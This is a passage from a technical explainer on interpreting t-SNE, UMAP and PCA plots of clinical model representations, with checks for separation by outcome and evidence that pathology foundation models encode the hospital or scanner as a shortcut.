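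A t-SNE plot can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data. With 400 points from two distinct clouds in 2,000 dimensions, adding a single point at their overall average destroys the clusters on the plot, because the new point becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. The PCA plot barely changes. A hospital is unlikely to have such a patient, because in so many dimensions real patients lie far from the average. One added point affected UMAP less, although several could change the shape of its clusters.

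### Which readings are safe

t-SNE plots can still be informative despite these results. In the worked example, all 49 of a patient's nearest neighbours still share the patient's outcome after 100 is added, so the plot correctly shows two groups, though it doesn't show how strong they are. Ignoring an added constant can even be useful, because the constant may be noise that keeps distance-based methods from finding real groups.

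Several proofs since 2018 also support t-SNE, establishing that under suitable settings it will show clusters that are sufficiently well separated in the data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* cites some of these proofs but calls for further ones that specify how much noise the clusters can withstand. The proofs start from clusters in the data and conclude that the plot will show them, whereas a reader of a medical paper has only the plot and must infer the clusters from it. The theorems in the previous part show that the strength of the clusters cannot be inferred this way.

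The same guide compared six methods on four data sets, and t-SNE kept the largest share of each point's ten nearest neighbours. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to reproduce all the distances between points, preserved distances better overall.

Jeon, Park and colleagues reviewed earlier benchmarks and user studies in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026) and divided the methods in a similar way. They rated t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for identifying neighbours, clusters and outliers, and PCA and MDS as suitable for judging distances, densities and how far apart labelled classes are. The table below mostly follows their ratings, with changes based on the shadow argument and the theorem on outliers.

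| What a reader infers | From a PCA plot | From a t-SNE or UMAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| These two patients are near neighbours | Risky: they may differ along directions not shown | Usually reasonable, after a check on neighbours |
| These patients form a cluster | A gap is real, but clusters can be hidden | Reasonable as a lead; the strength is unknown |
| These two clusters are far apart | Reasonable if the axes capture much of the variance | No |
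| This cluster is more varied than that one | Reasonable on the same condition | No |
| This patient is an extreme outlier | Often | No |

Jeon and colleagues rate t-SNE and UMAP favourably for identifying outliers, largely because people in a user study did better with them than with PCA. One version of the task is to decide whether a dot belongs to a nearby cluster, which depends on its neighbours. How extreme the patient is depends on distance, which t-SNE does not preserve. A reader could answer both questions without a plot by measuring the patient's distances to the nearest neighbours in the hidden space.

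Most medical papers use these plots to judge how well labelled classes separate. Jeon and colleagues note that researchers commonly do this to explain how a supervised model tells classes apart. They find that t-SNE and UMAP can show how mixed the classes are but tend to exaggerate the distance between them. Thorough mixing of two classes on a t-SNE plot is therefore informative, but the width of a gap between them is not.

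A projection can also split patients into separate clusters when risk rises gradually from one patient to the next. One of the guide's data sets follows cells from laboratory-grown brain tissue over 120 days of development. Methods designed for gradual change showed this development as a continuous path, but UMAP and especially t-SNE broke it into separate clusters. In the genome plots, a person with parents from two continents could appear inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. A patient at intermediate risk could likewise appear among the low-risk patients, and patients would then appear to fall into two groups even though they form a continuum in the hidden space.

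### How researchers misread the plots

Jeon and colleagues also examined 136 visual analytics papers to count how often researchers use these methods for unsuitable tasks. Of these papers, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Papers on finding neighbours or clusters mostly used a suitable method, but those on distances, densities or class separation did so much less often. Across all the papers, 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Jeon and colleagues also rated about half of the uses of PCA and MDS as misuse.

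"Misuse" here means a mismatch between method and task. Jeon and colleagues could not take the settings into account, because nearly all the papers left them out, and they did not check whether the papers' conclusions were false. The figures therefore measure how often researchers use a method that doesn't match the task, but not how often this leads to a false conclusion.

Their interviews with 12 people who use these methods help explain the numbers. Five had trouble choosing a final plot because the results varied so much with the settings, and three of them said they did not know how to choose the settings. Three of the 12 said they used UMAP because reviewers might criticize a less familiar method. Reviewers would change that incentive if they asked for a PCA plot or a silhouette score.

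Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common use of dimensionality reduction, in 46 papers, was to compare several clusters. They found that researchers commonly interpreted distances between clusters on plots that do not preserve those distances. Some drew grid lines or labelled axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2", as if the axes had a meaning. Papers usually named the software but not settings such as perplexity, so the researchers may have tried several settings and kept the plot that best fitted their hypothesis.

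Cashman and colleagues also describe a practice that closely resembles the medical one. Researchers measure known groups in a new way, project the measurements, see that the groups separate and conclude that the measurements contain the information needed to distinguish them. One team did this to show that an "electronic tongue", a set of electrodes, could distinguish honeys by the flowers they came from. Cashman and colleagues call this confirmatory use and suggest training a classifier instead, because a classifier can use all the dimensions, most of which a plot discards.

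PCA was by far the most common method in these four fields, and Cashman and colleagues consider it inappropriate for finding clusters. That seems right when researchers are looking for unknown groups, because points close together on a PCA plot may be far apart in the full data. But it seems too strict when the groups are known beforehand and the plot shows a gap between them, since PCA cannot create a gap that is absent from the full data.

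Another error on their list is running statistical tests on projected data. A medical example comes from *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, which describes networks that estimate the state of a heart chamber from a standard heart tracing. The paper usefully reports its t-SNE settings in full (a perplexity of 200, the seed and the number of iterations). To test whether one group of participants differed from two others by more than age could explain, the researchers fitted a regression to the participants' positions along the first t-SNE axis. But rotating a t-SNE map leaves its mismatch score unchanged, so the direction of the first axis is arbitrary. A quarter turn would swap the two axes and could change the result. Running the same regression on the network's own representations, or on their principal components, would avoid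 this problem.

### The dispute over single-cell data

Much of the debate about these plots comes from biology, where papers routinely use t-SNE or UMAP to plot individual cells by the activity of thousands of genes. Chari and Pachter (2023) argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* that going from hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably causes significant distortion. They considered the plots as arbitrary as forcing the data into the shape of an elephant, and counterproductive even for exploring data. They recommended starting from a specific hypothesis and choosing a projection to suit it.

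Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that this conclusion depended on the wrong measures. They concede that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances. But they report that the t-SNE and UMAP plots carry relevant biological information, and the elephant-shaped plot does not, when judged by whether neighbouring cells stay neighbours and cells of the same known type stay together.

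Both sides can be right, because they measured different things. Chari and Pachter's objection applies to reading distances from the plot, while Lause and colleagues defend using it to find neighbours. Plots of patients may be harder to judge than plots of cells. Biologists often have independent evidence of distinct cell types to check the clusters against, but clinicians have less reason to expect that patients who die and patients who survive form two distinct types.

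The defenders also set limits that rule out much of the medical use of these plots. Kobak co-wrote *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, which compares the plots to microscopes and says they are useful for finding things nobody was looking for, such as mislabelled or duplicated samples. But the guide also says that such a plot "should not be used to support definitive scientific statements about the data". Researchers should treat what they see as a hypothesis and test it some other way. On this view, a paper that offers only a t-SNE plot as evidence of separation has not yet tested its claim.

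Other researchers have built tools to find the unreliable parts of a plot. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* presents a method that flags cells with doubtful positions and helps choose settings for t-SNE and UMAP. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes software that shows where a plot distorts distances. Both tools were made for plots of cells, but plots of patients have the same problem.

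### Checks to run

The most important check is for the developer to measure separation in the hidden space itself, by computing the silhouette score of the outcome groups from the test patients' full representations. Because this score can be low in high dimensions even when the groups are real, it helps to add a measure based on neighbours, such as the share of each patient's ten nearest neighbours who had the same outcome. In the worked example, that share is 100% both before and after adding 100, while the silhouette score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. A reader with both numbers would know that the groups are distinct but that the difference between them is small compared with the variation among patients.

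Both measures depend on how one defines distance. If one number in the representation ranges over thousands and the others stay between 0 and 1, that number will dominate the straight-line distance. The developer should say which distance the calculation uses and whether the numbers were rescaled first, and should use the same distance for the plot.

The next check is how well the plot preserves each patient's neighbours. For each patient, the developer lists the ten nearest neighbours in the hidden space and the ten nearest on the plot, then counts how many appear in both lists. The average share is called the neighbour preservation. With 268 patients, a random arrangement of points would preserve about 4%. There is no agreed threshold for a good plot, because nobody knows the best score that a two-dimensional plot of a given data set could reach, but the measure is useful for comparing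 two plots of the same patients. If the argument relies on distances, the developer should also report the correlation between distances in the hidden space and distances on the plot. A PCA plot should show the share of variance on each axis.

Repeating the projection with several seeds and a range of perplexities also takes little work, as does publishing the extra plots in a supplement. A cluster that appears at only one perplexity or with only one seed deserves little trust. However, stable plots can still be inaccurate. The two data sets in the worked example would give misleadingly similar plots at every perplexity.

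Adding a second projection method is therefore more useful than running the first with a tenth random seed. PCA complements t-SNE and UMAP because it can hide real gaps between groups, whereas they can exaggerate small ones. If the groups separate on both plots, the gap is real. If they separate only on the t-SNE plot, there may be a real difference that takes more than two directions to show, or a weak one that t-SNE has enlarged. Telling these apart requires measurements in the hidden space.

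DeepOSSA's figure would be a good one to test with these checks. Zhu and colleagues reported a distance of 14.83 between the centres of the two outcome groups, but how well the groups separate also depends on their spread. If both groups were round, bell-shaped clouds with a standard deviation of 5 units along each axis, about 93% of patients would lie closer to their own group's centre than to the other one. With a standard deviation of 20 units, only about 64% would, where 50% would mean no separation. Either percentage would describe the t-SNE map and not the hidden space, and the distance itself would change with the perplexity, the number of patients and the number of iterations.

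The choice of distance in the hidden space needs particular care because the transformer path standardises its output and the linear path does not. The path with the larger output values will have more influence on every distance, so both the measures and the plot are worth producing separately for each path.

Of the 268 test patients, 94 died. If deaths were scattered at random through the hidden space, about 35% of the nearest neighbours of a patient who died would also have died, and this is the baseline for the neighbour measure. A share of 70% would support the statement that the groups form distinguishable clusters, but 40% would be too close to the baseline to support it, however far apart the two centres were on the map.

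## Checking what separation by outcome adds to the accuracy figures

Suppose a plot passes these checks, and the test patients who died do lie apart from the survivors in the hidden space. This separation is expected in a network trained to predict death. The network calculates each patient's risk from the patient's position in that space, so if the risks differ between the two groups, the positions must differ too. The AUROC already measures how well the predicted risks separate the groups, so the plot is worth adding only if it shows something more.

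### Why training spreads patients by outcome

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) describes the standard design, in which all the layers but the last compute the representation and the last layer takes a weighted sum of the representation's numbers. The invented model's z is such a sum, with weights of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the risk rises with z.

The three weights define a direction in the hidden space, and z depends only on how far along that direction a patient lies. Moving one unit along it raises z by √(1.2² + 0.9² + 0.5²), or 1.58. Patients A and C have z values of 0.9 and −2.25, a difference of 3.15, so they must be at least 3.15 / 1.58 = 1.99 units apart. (They are actually 3.08 apart, because they also differ in other directions.)

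The same reasoning applies to groups. Separation by outcome along this direction restates the AUROC, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, and patients lie along the direction in the same order. An AUROC of 0.806 means that a random patient who died lies further along it than a random survivor 80.6% of the time.

A plot can still fail to show the separation, because most of the variation among patients may lie in other directions. Earlier layers are less constrained because more calculation comes between them and the predicted risk. If the last step is a small network, as in DeepOSSA, patients with different predicted risks must have different positions, but a flat boundary won't necessarily divide the two outcome groups.

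Colouring the dots by the model's own predicted risk, as Zhu and colleagues did, is close to circular, because the model computes that risk from the numbers being plotted. At most, such a figure tests the projection, because jumbled colours would mean that the projection has lost the direction that determines the risk.

### How far apart an AUROC puts the groups

The AUROC also limits how clean the separation can be. Take a simple case, in which the z scores of the patients who died and of the survivors both follow normal (bell-shaped) curves with the same standard deviation, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart. If one patient is drawn at random from each group, the difference between their scores is also normal, with an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

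AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. The overlap, or the area the two curves share, is 2 × Φ(−d / 2).

DeepOSSA's AUROC of 0.806 gives d / √2 = 0.863, so d is about 1.22 and the curves overlap by about 54%. A cut-off halfway between the averages would leave 27% of each group on the wrong side. Other values work out as follows:

| AUROC | Distance between averages (standard deviations) | Overlap | Share of each group on the wrong side of the midpoint |
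|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 71% | 36% |
| 0.806 | 1.22 | 54% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 36% | 18% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 24% | 12% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 10% | 5% |

Even at 0.95, which would be an excellent result for most clinical outcomes, about one patient in eight is on the wrong side.

Real scores need not be normally distributed, and two islands are possible at an AUROC of 0.806. For example, the model could give every patient in one island the same high risk and every patient in the other the same low risk. Counting ties as half, the AUROC would be 0.806 if the high-risk island contained 80.6% of the patients who died and the low-risk island contained 80.6% of the survivors. In DeepOSSA's test set, where 94 of 268 patients died, this would put about 18 of the patients who died in the low-risk island and about 34 survivors in the high-risk one, so about 52 dots would be the wrong colour for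 their island.

If the plot shows two clusters with almost no patients of the other outcome in either, but the AUROC is lower than that separation suggests, the mismatch needs explaining. The projection is unlikely to be the cause if it did not use the outcomes, because t-SNE can widen a gap between groups but cannot sort patients by an outcome it is not given. UMAP can take the outcomes as an extra input, so it is worth asking whether the researchers used that option. The researchers may also have plotted training patients or left out patients who were hard to classify. Another possibility is that the hidden layer separates the outcomes in a way that the model's last step could use but does not, in which case refitting that step should raise the AUROC.

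### Training patients and random labels

Plots of training patients are the least informative, because a large network can fit almost any outcomes it is given. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained several networks. One network matched 100% of the random training labels but classified only 9.78% of the test images correctly, where guessing gives 10%. When trained on the true labels, the same network again matched 100% of the training labels, but it classified 85.75% of the test images correctly.

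The hidden layer can look the same too. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, kept training image classifiers after they had stopped making errors on the training images. Across seven datasets and three network designs, they observed four changes, which they named neural collapse:

1. The representations of all training images in a class converge on the class average.
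2. The class averages become equally far from the overall average and as far from each other as this allows.
3. The weights of the last step line up with the class averages.
4. The network ends up assigning each image to the class with the nearest average.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages, measured from the overall average, approaches −1 / (C − 1). For two classes this is −1, so the class averages lie on opposite sides of the overall average. In a fully collapsed mortality model, all the training patients who died would be represented by one point, and all the survivors by another.

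*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* found that sufficiently large networks collapsed in the same way on CIFAR10 even when the labels were completely random. A plot of training patients could therefore show two perfectly separate points even if the patients had been labelled dead or alive at random. The paper also compared three training algorithms on the true labels. All three led to collapse, but the networks differed notably in accuracy on test images, so models with nearly identical training plots can perform quite differently on new data.

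Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability among the benefits of collapse. That claim is reasonable for the last step, since anyone can follow the rule "choose the nearest average". But collapse does not make it any clearer how the earlier layers turn a patient's record into the representation that the rule uses.

Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) then checked whether test images collapse as well, in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They divided the spread within classes by the spread between class averages, so that complete collapse gives zero. The ratio fell close to zero for training images in many settings but stayed well above zero for test images in every setting. When they enlarged the training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the training clusters became looser while the test clusters became tighter.

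Collapse would also undermine the claim of similarity. Hui and colleagues describe a network that learns to sort ten kinds of image into two groups, "animals" and "objects". If the network collapsed completely on test images, nobody could recover the ten kinds from its representations with more than 20% accuracy, because five kinds would share each point. They found a milder effect in experiments where networks learned two broad groups first and then the individual classes. The more a network had collapsed in the first stage, the worse it did after the second. A mortality model with very tight clusters may similarly have lost the differences between causes of death.

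These experiments trained models for a very long time on photographs, mostly in classes of equal size. Developers of clinical models often stop training once performance on held-out patients stops improving, so their models may collapse only partly. The bias will still be in the same direction, with training patients looking better separated than new patients.

### When visual separation is informative

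In favour of the plots, researchers in visual analytics have found that the structure of a projection often predicts well how accurately a classifier can sort the original data, and that a projection can often reveal "confusion zones" where misclassified cases gather. A developer who plots the inputs before building a model can therefore learn whether the task looks feasible, and perhaps which cases will be hard to classify.

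Predicting accuracy from visual separation is less useful once the model exists, because a paper that already reports accuracy on test patients has the better measurement. The prediction can also be wrong. *iGAiVA* (2024), which describes a tool for improving text classifiers, includes a t-SNE plot of IT help desk requests in which two of the classes are poorly separated. The classifier still handled them fairly well, presumably by using features that the two plotted dimensions did not capture.

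Separation by outcome is more informative when the network was trained without outcome labels. In *Mining Electronic Health Records to Investigate Effectiveness of Ensemble Deep Clustering*, Samad, Hou and Ghosh (2026) call learning a well-separated embedding "trivial" when the labels are known. If patients who died separate from survivors in a network trained without outcomes, such as Ruan and colleagues' autoencoder, the outcome must be related to information in the records that the network learned to encode for a different training objective.

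But clusters in such a network need not correspond to the label. Samad and colleagues looked for groups among patients with heart failure and patients without cardiovascular disease, using 33 measurements such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values. They trained a network, without giving it the diagnoses, to produce representations of ten numbers that form clusters. The t-SNE plot for 7,332 men and women together shows two dominant groups, and Samad and colleagues say that the plots in general show improved visual separability.

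They also measured how well the clusters matched the diagnoses, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a chance one. For men and women together, the network's clusters scored 0.000. Ordinary k-means on the raw measurements scored 0.129, although its groups look less distinct on the plot. Matching each cluster to a diagnosis in the most favourable way gave the network an accuracy of 51.4%, whereas calling everybody free of heart failure would have given about 65%. The network did much better on men and women separately, and Samad and colleagues suggest that sex differences make disease clusters harder to find in the mixed group.

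Two studies of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data by solving a task built from the data, found similar gaps between how the clusters look and how useful they are. *eMargin* (Shamba, Bach and Taylor, 2025) trained a network on recordings such as electrocardiograms to give neighbouring moments similar representations, and added a margin that pushes neighbouring moments apart when the signal changes sharply. It tested the representations by training a simple linear classifier on them.

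Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026), in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?*, compared seven training methods in the same way. They plotted the results for a set of recorded arm gestures. Both studies also tested an untrained network with random weights:

| Data | Training method | How the representations look | Accuracy of the linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | eMargin | Silhouette score 0.80 | 62.4% |
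| ECG | TS2Vec, an older method | Silhouette score 0.45 | 77.7% |
| ECG | None (random weights) | Not reported | 65.5% |
| Gestures | DINO | Compact, well-separated clusters on the t-SNE plot | 30.5% |
| Gestures | LeJEPA | Separate but slightly looser clusters | 71.7% |
| Gestures | Next-patch prediction | Entangled classes | 55.1% |
| Gestures | None (random weights) | Not reported | 36.6% |

In both studies, the method with the tightest clusters did worse than a network that had learned nothing.

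The two failures probably have different causes. Shamba and colleagues calculated the silhouette score without using the class labels, so 0.80 means only that the representations form tight clusters. Their t-SNE plots show tight spirals, and in one of the other datasets a single spiral arm contains points from several activities. They suspect that the training objective rewards compactness whether or not it matches the classes. A silhouette score for the labelled groups, as recommended earlier for outcome groups, would have been a fairer guide.

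In the DINO plot, the dots were coloured by gesture, and the classes looked separate. Major and colleagues suggest that the information is present in the representations but in a form that a linear classifier cannot use, and they note that DINO's performance recovered when they retrained the whole network. So the plot may have shown the representations accurately. But a clinical prediction model whose last step is a weighted sum could not use that information either.

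These results show that tight clusters alone don't establish that a representation is good, though plots and accuracy may still agree in most cases. LeJEPA, for example, had both clear clusters and the highest accuracy on the gestures. Neither study involved patient outcomes, and a network trained directly on an outcome is less likely to form clusters unrelated to it.

### Comparisons to ask for

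A plot of the trained network's representations is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Five comparisons would help. All except the comparison with training patients should use the same patients. All except the comparison with logistic regression, which has no hidden layer, should use the same measurements in the hidden space, such as the share of neighbours with the same outcome.

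| Compare the test patients' representations with | If the outcome groups separate about equally well in both |
|---|---|
| The training patients' representations | The separation carries over to new patients |
| The raw inputs | The groups already differed in the data before the network processed them |
| The representations from an untrained network of the same design | Training added little to the separation |
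| The representations from a network trained on shuffled outcomes | The separation does not come from what the network learned about the outcome |
| The scores from a logistic regression | A weighted sum of the inputs is enough, and the hidden layers added little |

The first three require no new training and take little time. Raw inputs can do surprisingly well. K-means on the raw measurements came second overall in Samad and colleagues' ranking of 14 clustering methods across three groups of patients. The developer should rescale the inputs before measuring distances, as with the representations.

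An untrained network is also a demanding comparison, because random weights preserve many of the differences between inputs. On nine classification datasets, Major and colleagues found that a pre-trained network beat an untrained one in only 29 of 63 comparisons when both had a linear classifier on top. Printing the two plots side by side, as PULSE-ICU does, is therefore good practice. Including several untrained networks would be better still, since results can vary a lot with the random weights. On sleep recordings, Shamba and colleagues' untrained networks averaged 47% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

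For the shuffled comparison, the developer randomly reassigns the outcomes among the training patients, retrains the network and makes two plots. The first shows the training patients coloured by their shuffled outcomes, and any separation in it is due entirely to memorisation. The second shows the test patients coloured by their real outcomes. Some structure may remain in this plot, because the retrained network has still learned something from the patient data. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images, and that this can even help them learn a real task afterwards. The original network therefore has to separate the test patients clearly better than the retrained one.

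Logistic regression gives each patient a single score, so the natural comparison is between histograms of that score for each outcome and the same histograms of the network's z. For survival data, Cox regression can take its place. DeepOSSA's Cox regression had an AUROC of 0.780, which under the same normal curves puts the two outcome groups' averages 1.09 standard deviations apart, with an overlap of about 59%. The network increased the distance to 1.22 and reduced the overlap to 54%, but an improvement of 0.13 standard deviations would be very hard to see on a scatter plot.

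Histograms of the predicted score also need no projection, and they show directly how far the model separates the outcomes. Unlike a histogram, a scatter plot can show how patients with similar scores differ. For example, the survivors whom a model wrongly rated as high risk might all lie in one corner of the hidden space, which the AUROC would not reveal. The developers could then look up what those patients had in common.

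## Recolouring the plot by hospital, scanner and demographic group

Recolouring a plot is the quickest way to find out what the patients in one corner of it have in common. Developers can colour the dots by hospital, scanner, year of admission or sex instead of by outcome. If one colour gathers in one region, the representations contain information about that attribute, and the model may be using it. Embedding plots have been most useful when recoloured this way, because they have led researchers to faults that did not show up in the accuracy figures.

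### How a model can score well for the wrong reason

Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 tissue images, and their laboratories stain slides slightly differently. At hospital A, 90% of the images are malignant, compared with 10% at hospital B. A model that classified images by stain alone would have an AUROC of 0.90 on test images from these hospitals, but would do no better than guessing at a third hospital.

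The stain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in a given dataset for a reason unrelated to the disease. The AUROC would not reveal it, and neither would a plot coloured by outcome, since the malignant and benign images would form two well-separated clusters. Colouring the same dots by hospital would show that each cluster contains the images from one hospital.

Health records contain shortcuts too. If one hospital's note template mentions a ventilator for every patient, the invented model gives a patient there with average lactate, average age and no sepsis code the representation (0, 1, 1) and a predicted risk of 17%. An identical patient at a hospital without that template has the representation (0, 0, 0) and a predicted risk of 5%.

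### Medical centres in pathology images

The fullest demonstration concerns pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge collections of tissue images, mostly without diagnostic labels. Other developers feed these networks' representations into smaller models that predict a diagnosis or a mutation, so a fault in one foundation model can spread to many clinical prediction models.

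De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) studied ten public models of this kind in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They chose five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five medical centres from a public archive, which had data for 20 of the 25 possible pairings of cancer and centre. They took ten slides from each of these 20 pairings and ten small patches from each slide, for a total of 2,000 patches. Because every available pairing contributed 100 patches, the centre predicts the cancer much less well than it would in most hospital archives.

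Each model's t-SNE map appears twice, coloured once by cancer type and once by centre. The dots look partly sorted by cancer type, but in general they look more strongly sorted by centre. On the map for a model called Phikon-v2, the centres separate so well that a dot's position almost always identifies its centre.

A t-SNE map can exaggerate gaps, so de Jong and colleagues also measured the pattern in the hidden space. For each patch they found the 50 nearest neighbours and calculated a *robustness index*:

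robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

If 30 of a patch's 50 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. A model's index is the total of the first count over all patches divided by the total of the second. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1, which means that neighbours shared a patch's cancer type more often than its centre.

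A high index does not guarantee a useful model, so it should be reported with an accuracy figure. With this mix of patches, neighbours drawn at random would share the cancer type 21% of the time and the centre equally often, so a representation that contained no information would also score about 1.

De Jong and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the full representations. With Phikon-v2, it identified the centre of 99.3% of patches and the cancer type of 83%. This comparison somewhat understates how well the representations capture cancer type, because some patches contain too little tissue of the right kind to show where the cancer started, while every patch was stained by a laboratory. But the regression still identified the centre almost every time, and even with Virchow2 it was right for about 96% of patches.

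They then examined the errors of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common cancer type among its neighbours. Each error can be traced to the neighbours that caused it. All five centres supplied breast and colon cancer patches, so for these cancers about one in five of those neighbours should come from the patch's own centre if the centre makes no difference. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

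A logistic regression could give no weight to information about the centre, but it tended to fail on the same patches where the nearest-neighbour classifier had made centre-related errors. This suggests that the centre affects it too, although some of those patches may be hard to classify for other reasons.

### Better measurements of the same pattern

The original index has a flaw. A neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts above and below the line, and other patches from the same slide always share both. PathoROB, a benchmark from a team that includes de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen, therefore excludes patches from the same slide and counts only the neighbours that match in one respect:

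new index = same class, other centre / (same class, other centre + other class, same centre)

Suppose that in the example above, 25 of the 50 neighbours share both cancer type and centre. Then 5 share only the cancer type, 15 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The new index is 5/20, or 0.25, compared with 0.75 for the old one. The balance point is also 0.5 instead of 1, so readers should check which version a paper uses before comparing scores.

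The PathoROB team published its results in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind much of the work, simple classifiers could identify the hospital from the representations of 20 models with 88–98% accuracy. On t-SNE plots of images from two hospitals, Phikon-v2's points split first by hospital, while Virchow2's split first into tumour and normal tissue, then by hospital. The team trained a classifier that learned to use the hospital as a shortcut and confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that had mostly supplied healthy tissue.

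Aignostics, a company that helped to build the benchmark, uses it to promote a model of its own, so a check by another group is welcome. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) provided one in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*. On Camelyon, the benchmark's set of tumour and normal tissue, they found that only 10–46% of images, depending on the model, had any neighbour that counted towards the new index. Different models' scores are therefore based on different images.

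Their alternative gives every image a score. Let *s* be the average distance to the five nearest images of the same class from other centres, and *o* the average distance to the five nearest images of the other class from the same centre. Then

margin = (o − s) / (o + s)

If *s* is 0.2 and *o* is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that an image lies closer to the wrong kind of tissue from its own hospital than to the right kind from elsewhere. Some of the results on Camelyon were:

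| Model | Accuracy for centre, from neighbours | New index | Median margin | Images with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 13% |
| CONCH | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 23% |
| UNI | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65% |
| Phikon-v2 | 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93% |
| Hibou-L | 100% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99% |
| DINOv2-B (trained on everyday images) | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 35% |

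DINOv2-B is a control that was not trained on pathology images, yet the centre can still be identified from its representations nine times out of ten. The laboratory's signature is so plain in the images that almost any network will encode it. Models differ in how far the signature outweighs the tissue in their representations.

Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were increasingly linked, and measured how much performance each model lost. Models with higher median margins lost less, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on images from the training centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on images from new centres.

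Merely recovering the attribute can be much less informative. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) looked at models of blood-cell images and could recover the scanner from all of them, even within a single class of white blood cell. But recovery accuracy had almost no relation to how much each model's performance dropped on other data sets (a rank correlation of about −0.09). Recovery accuracy was near its maximum for all the models, so it could hardly distinguish between them.

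A simpler measure is the silhouette score, which *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) calculates with the centres as the groups. A low score is better here.

Developers have started to fix the fault. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training that raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports gains for every model tested, with only small changes in how well neighbours matched on tissue class. Plots coloured by outcome do not seem to have led to comparable improvements.

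One reason to still draw the map is that every one of these measures needs a label. Grisi and colleagues concede that their margin cannot detect a confounder that nobody has specified in advance. A cluster on a map is visible before anyone knows what it is, and a developer can then inspect the images or records in it.

### Scanners and sources of data

The same procedure works outside pathology. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) projected the representations of brain scans from seven sites and found that the sites separated clearly and one was far from the rest. That site used a scanner from a different manufacturer than most of the others and a different pattern of image acquisition, which probably explains the gap.

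Readers should treat some of the paper's plots with more caution because they also use linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Unlike PCA, LDA finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. If the labels are the sites, the plot will favour separation by site, and with enough dimensions and few patients it can show separation that is only noise. Readers of a recoloured plot should check that the projection was not fitted using the attribute that colours the points.

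In models of health records, how a diagnosis entered the record matters in the same way as which scanner took an image. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. The model predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses and a few facts such as smoking and weight.

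Delphi-2M's UMAP plot has one dot per disease code, not one per patient. The codes cluster mostly by their chapter in the diagnostic manual, although the chapters were not an input to the model. But some of the finer structure follows the source of the data. UK Biobank combines self-reports, general practice, hospital admissions and registries, and for many people one of these is missing. A missing source removes a whole set of diagnoses at once, and the model learned this pattern as well as medical ones.

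For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the model predicts rates about ten times as high for people who already have another hospital record as for people who don't. For septicaemia, which comes from hospital data in 93% of cases, the predicted rate is eight times as high. Part of this difference is surely real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it is an artefact of how UK Biobank assembled its data.

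Delphi-2M also uses the same list of numbers for a disease code when reading it and when calculating that disease's rate. Closeness on this map is therefore more directly related to the predictions than closeness on a map of patients usually is. The equivalent check for an ordinary clinical prediction model would be to colour the patients by which sources their records include.

### Sex and race in chest X-rays

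Most developers would gladly remove hospital and scanner effects from their models. Sex, race and age are harder to handle, because a disease can really be more common in one group, but a model can also learn to treat groups differently for no good reason. The most careful work on this with embedding plots is *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

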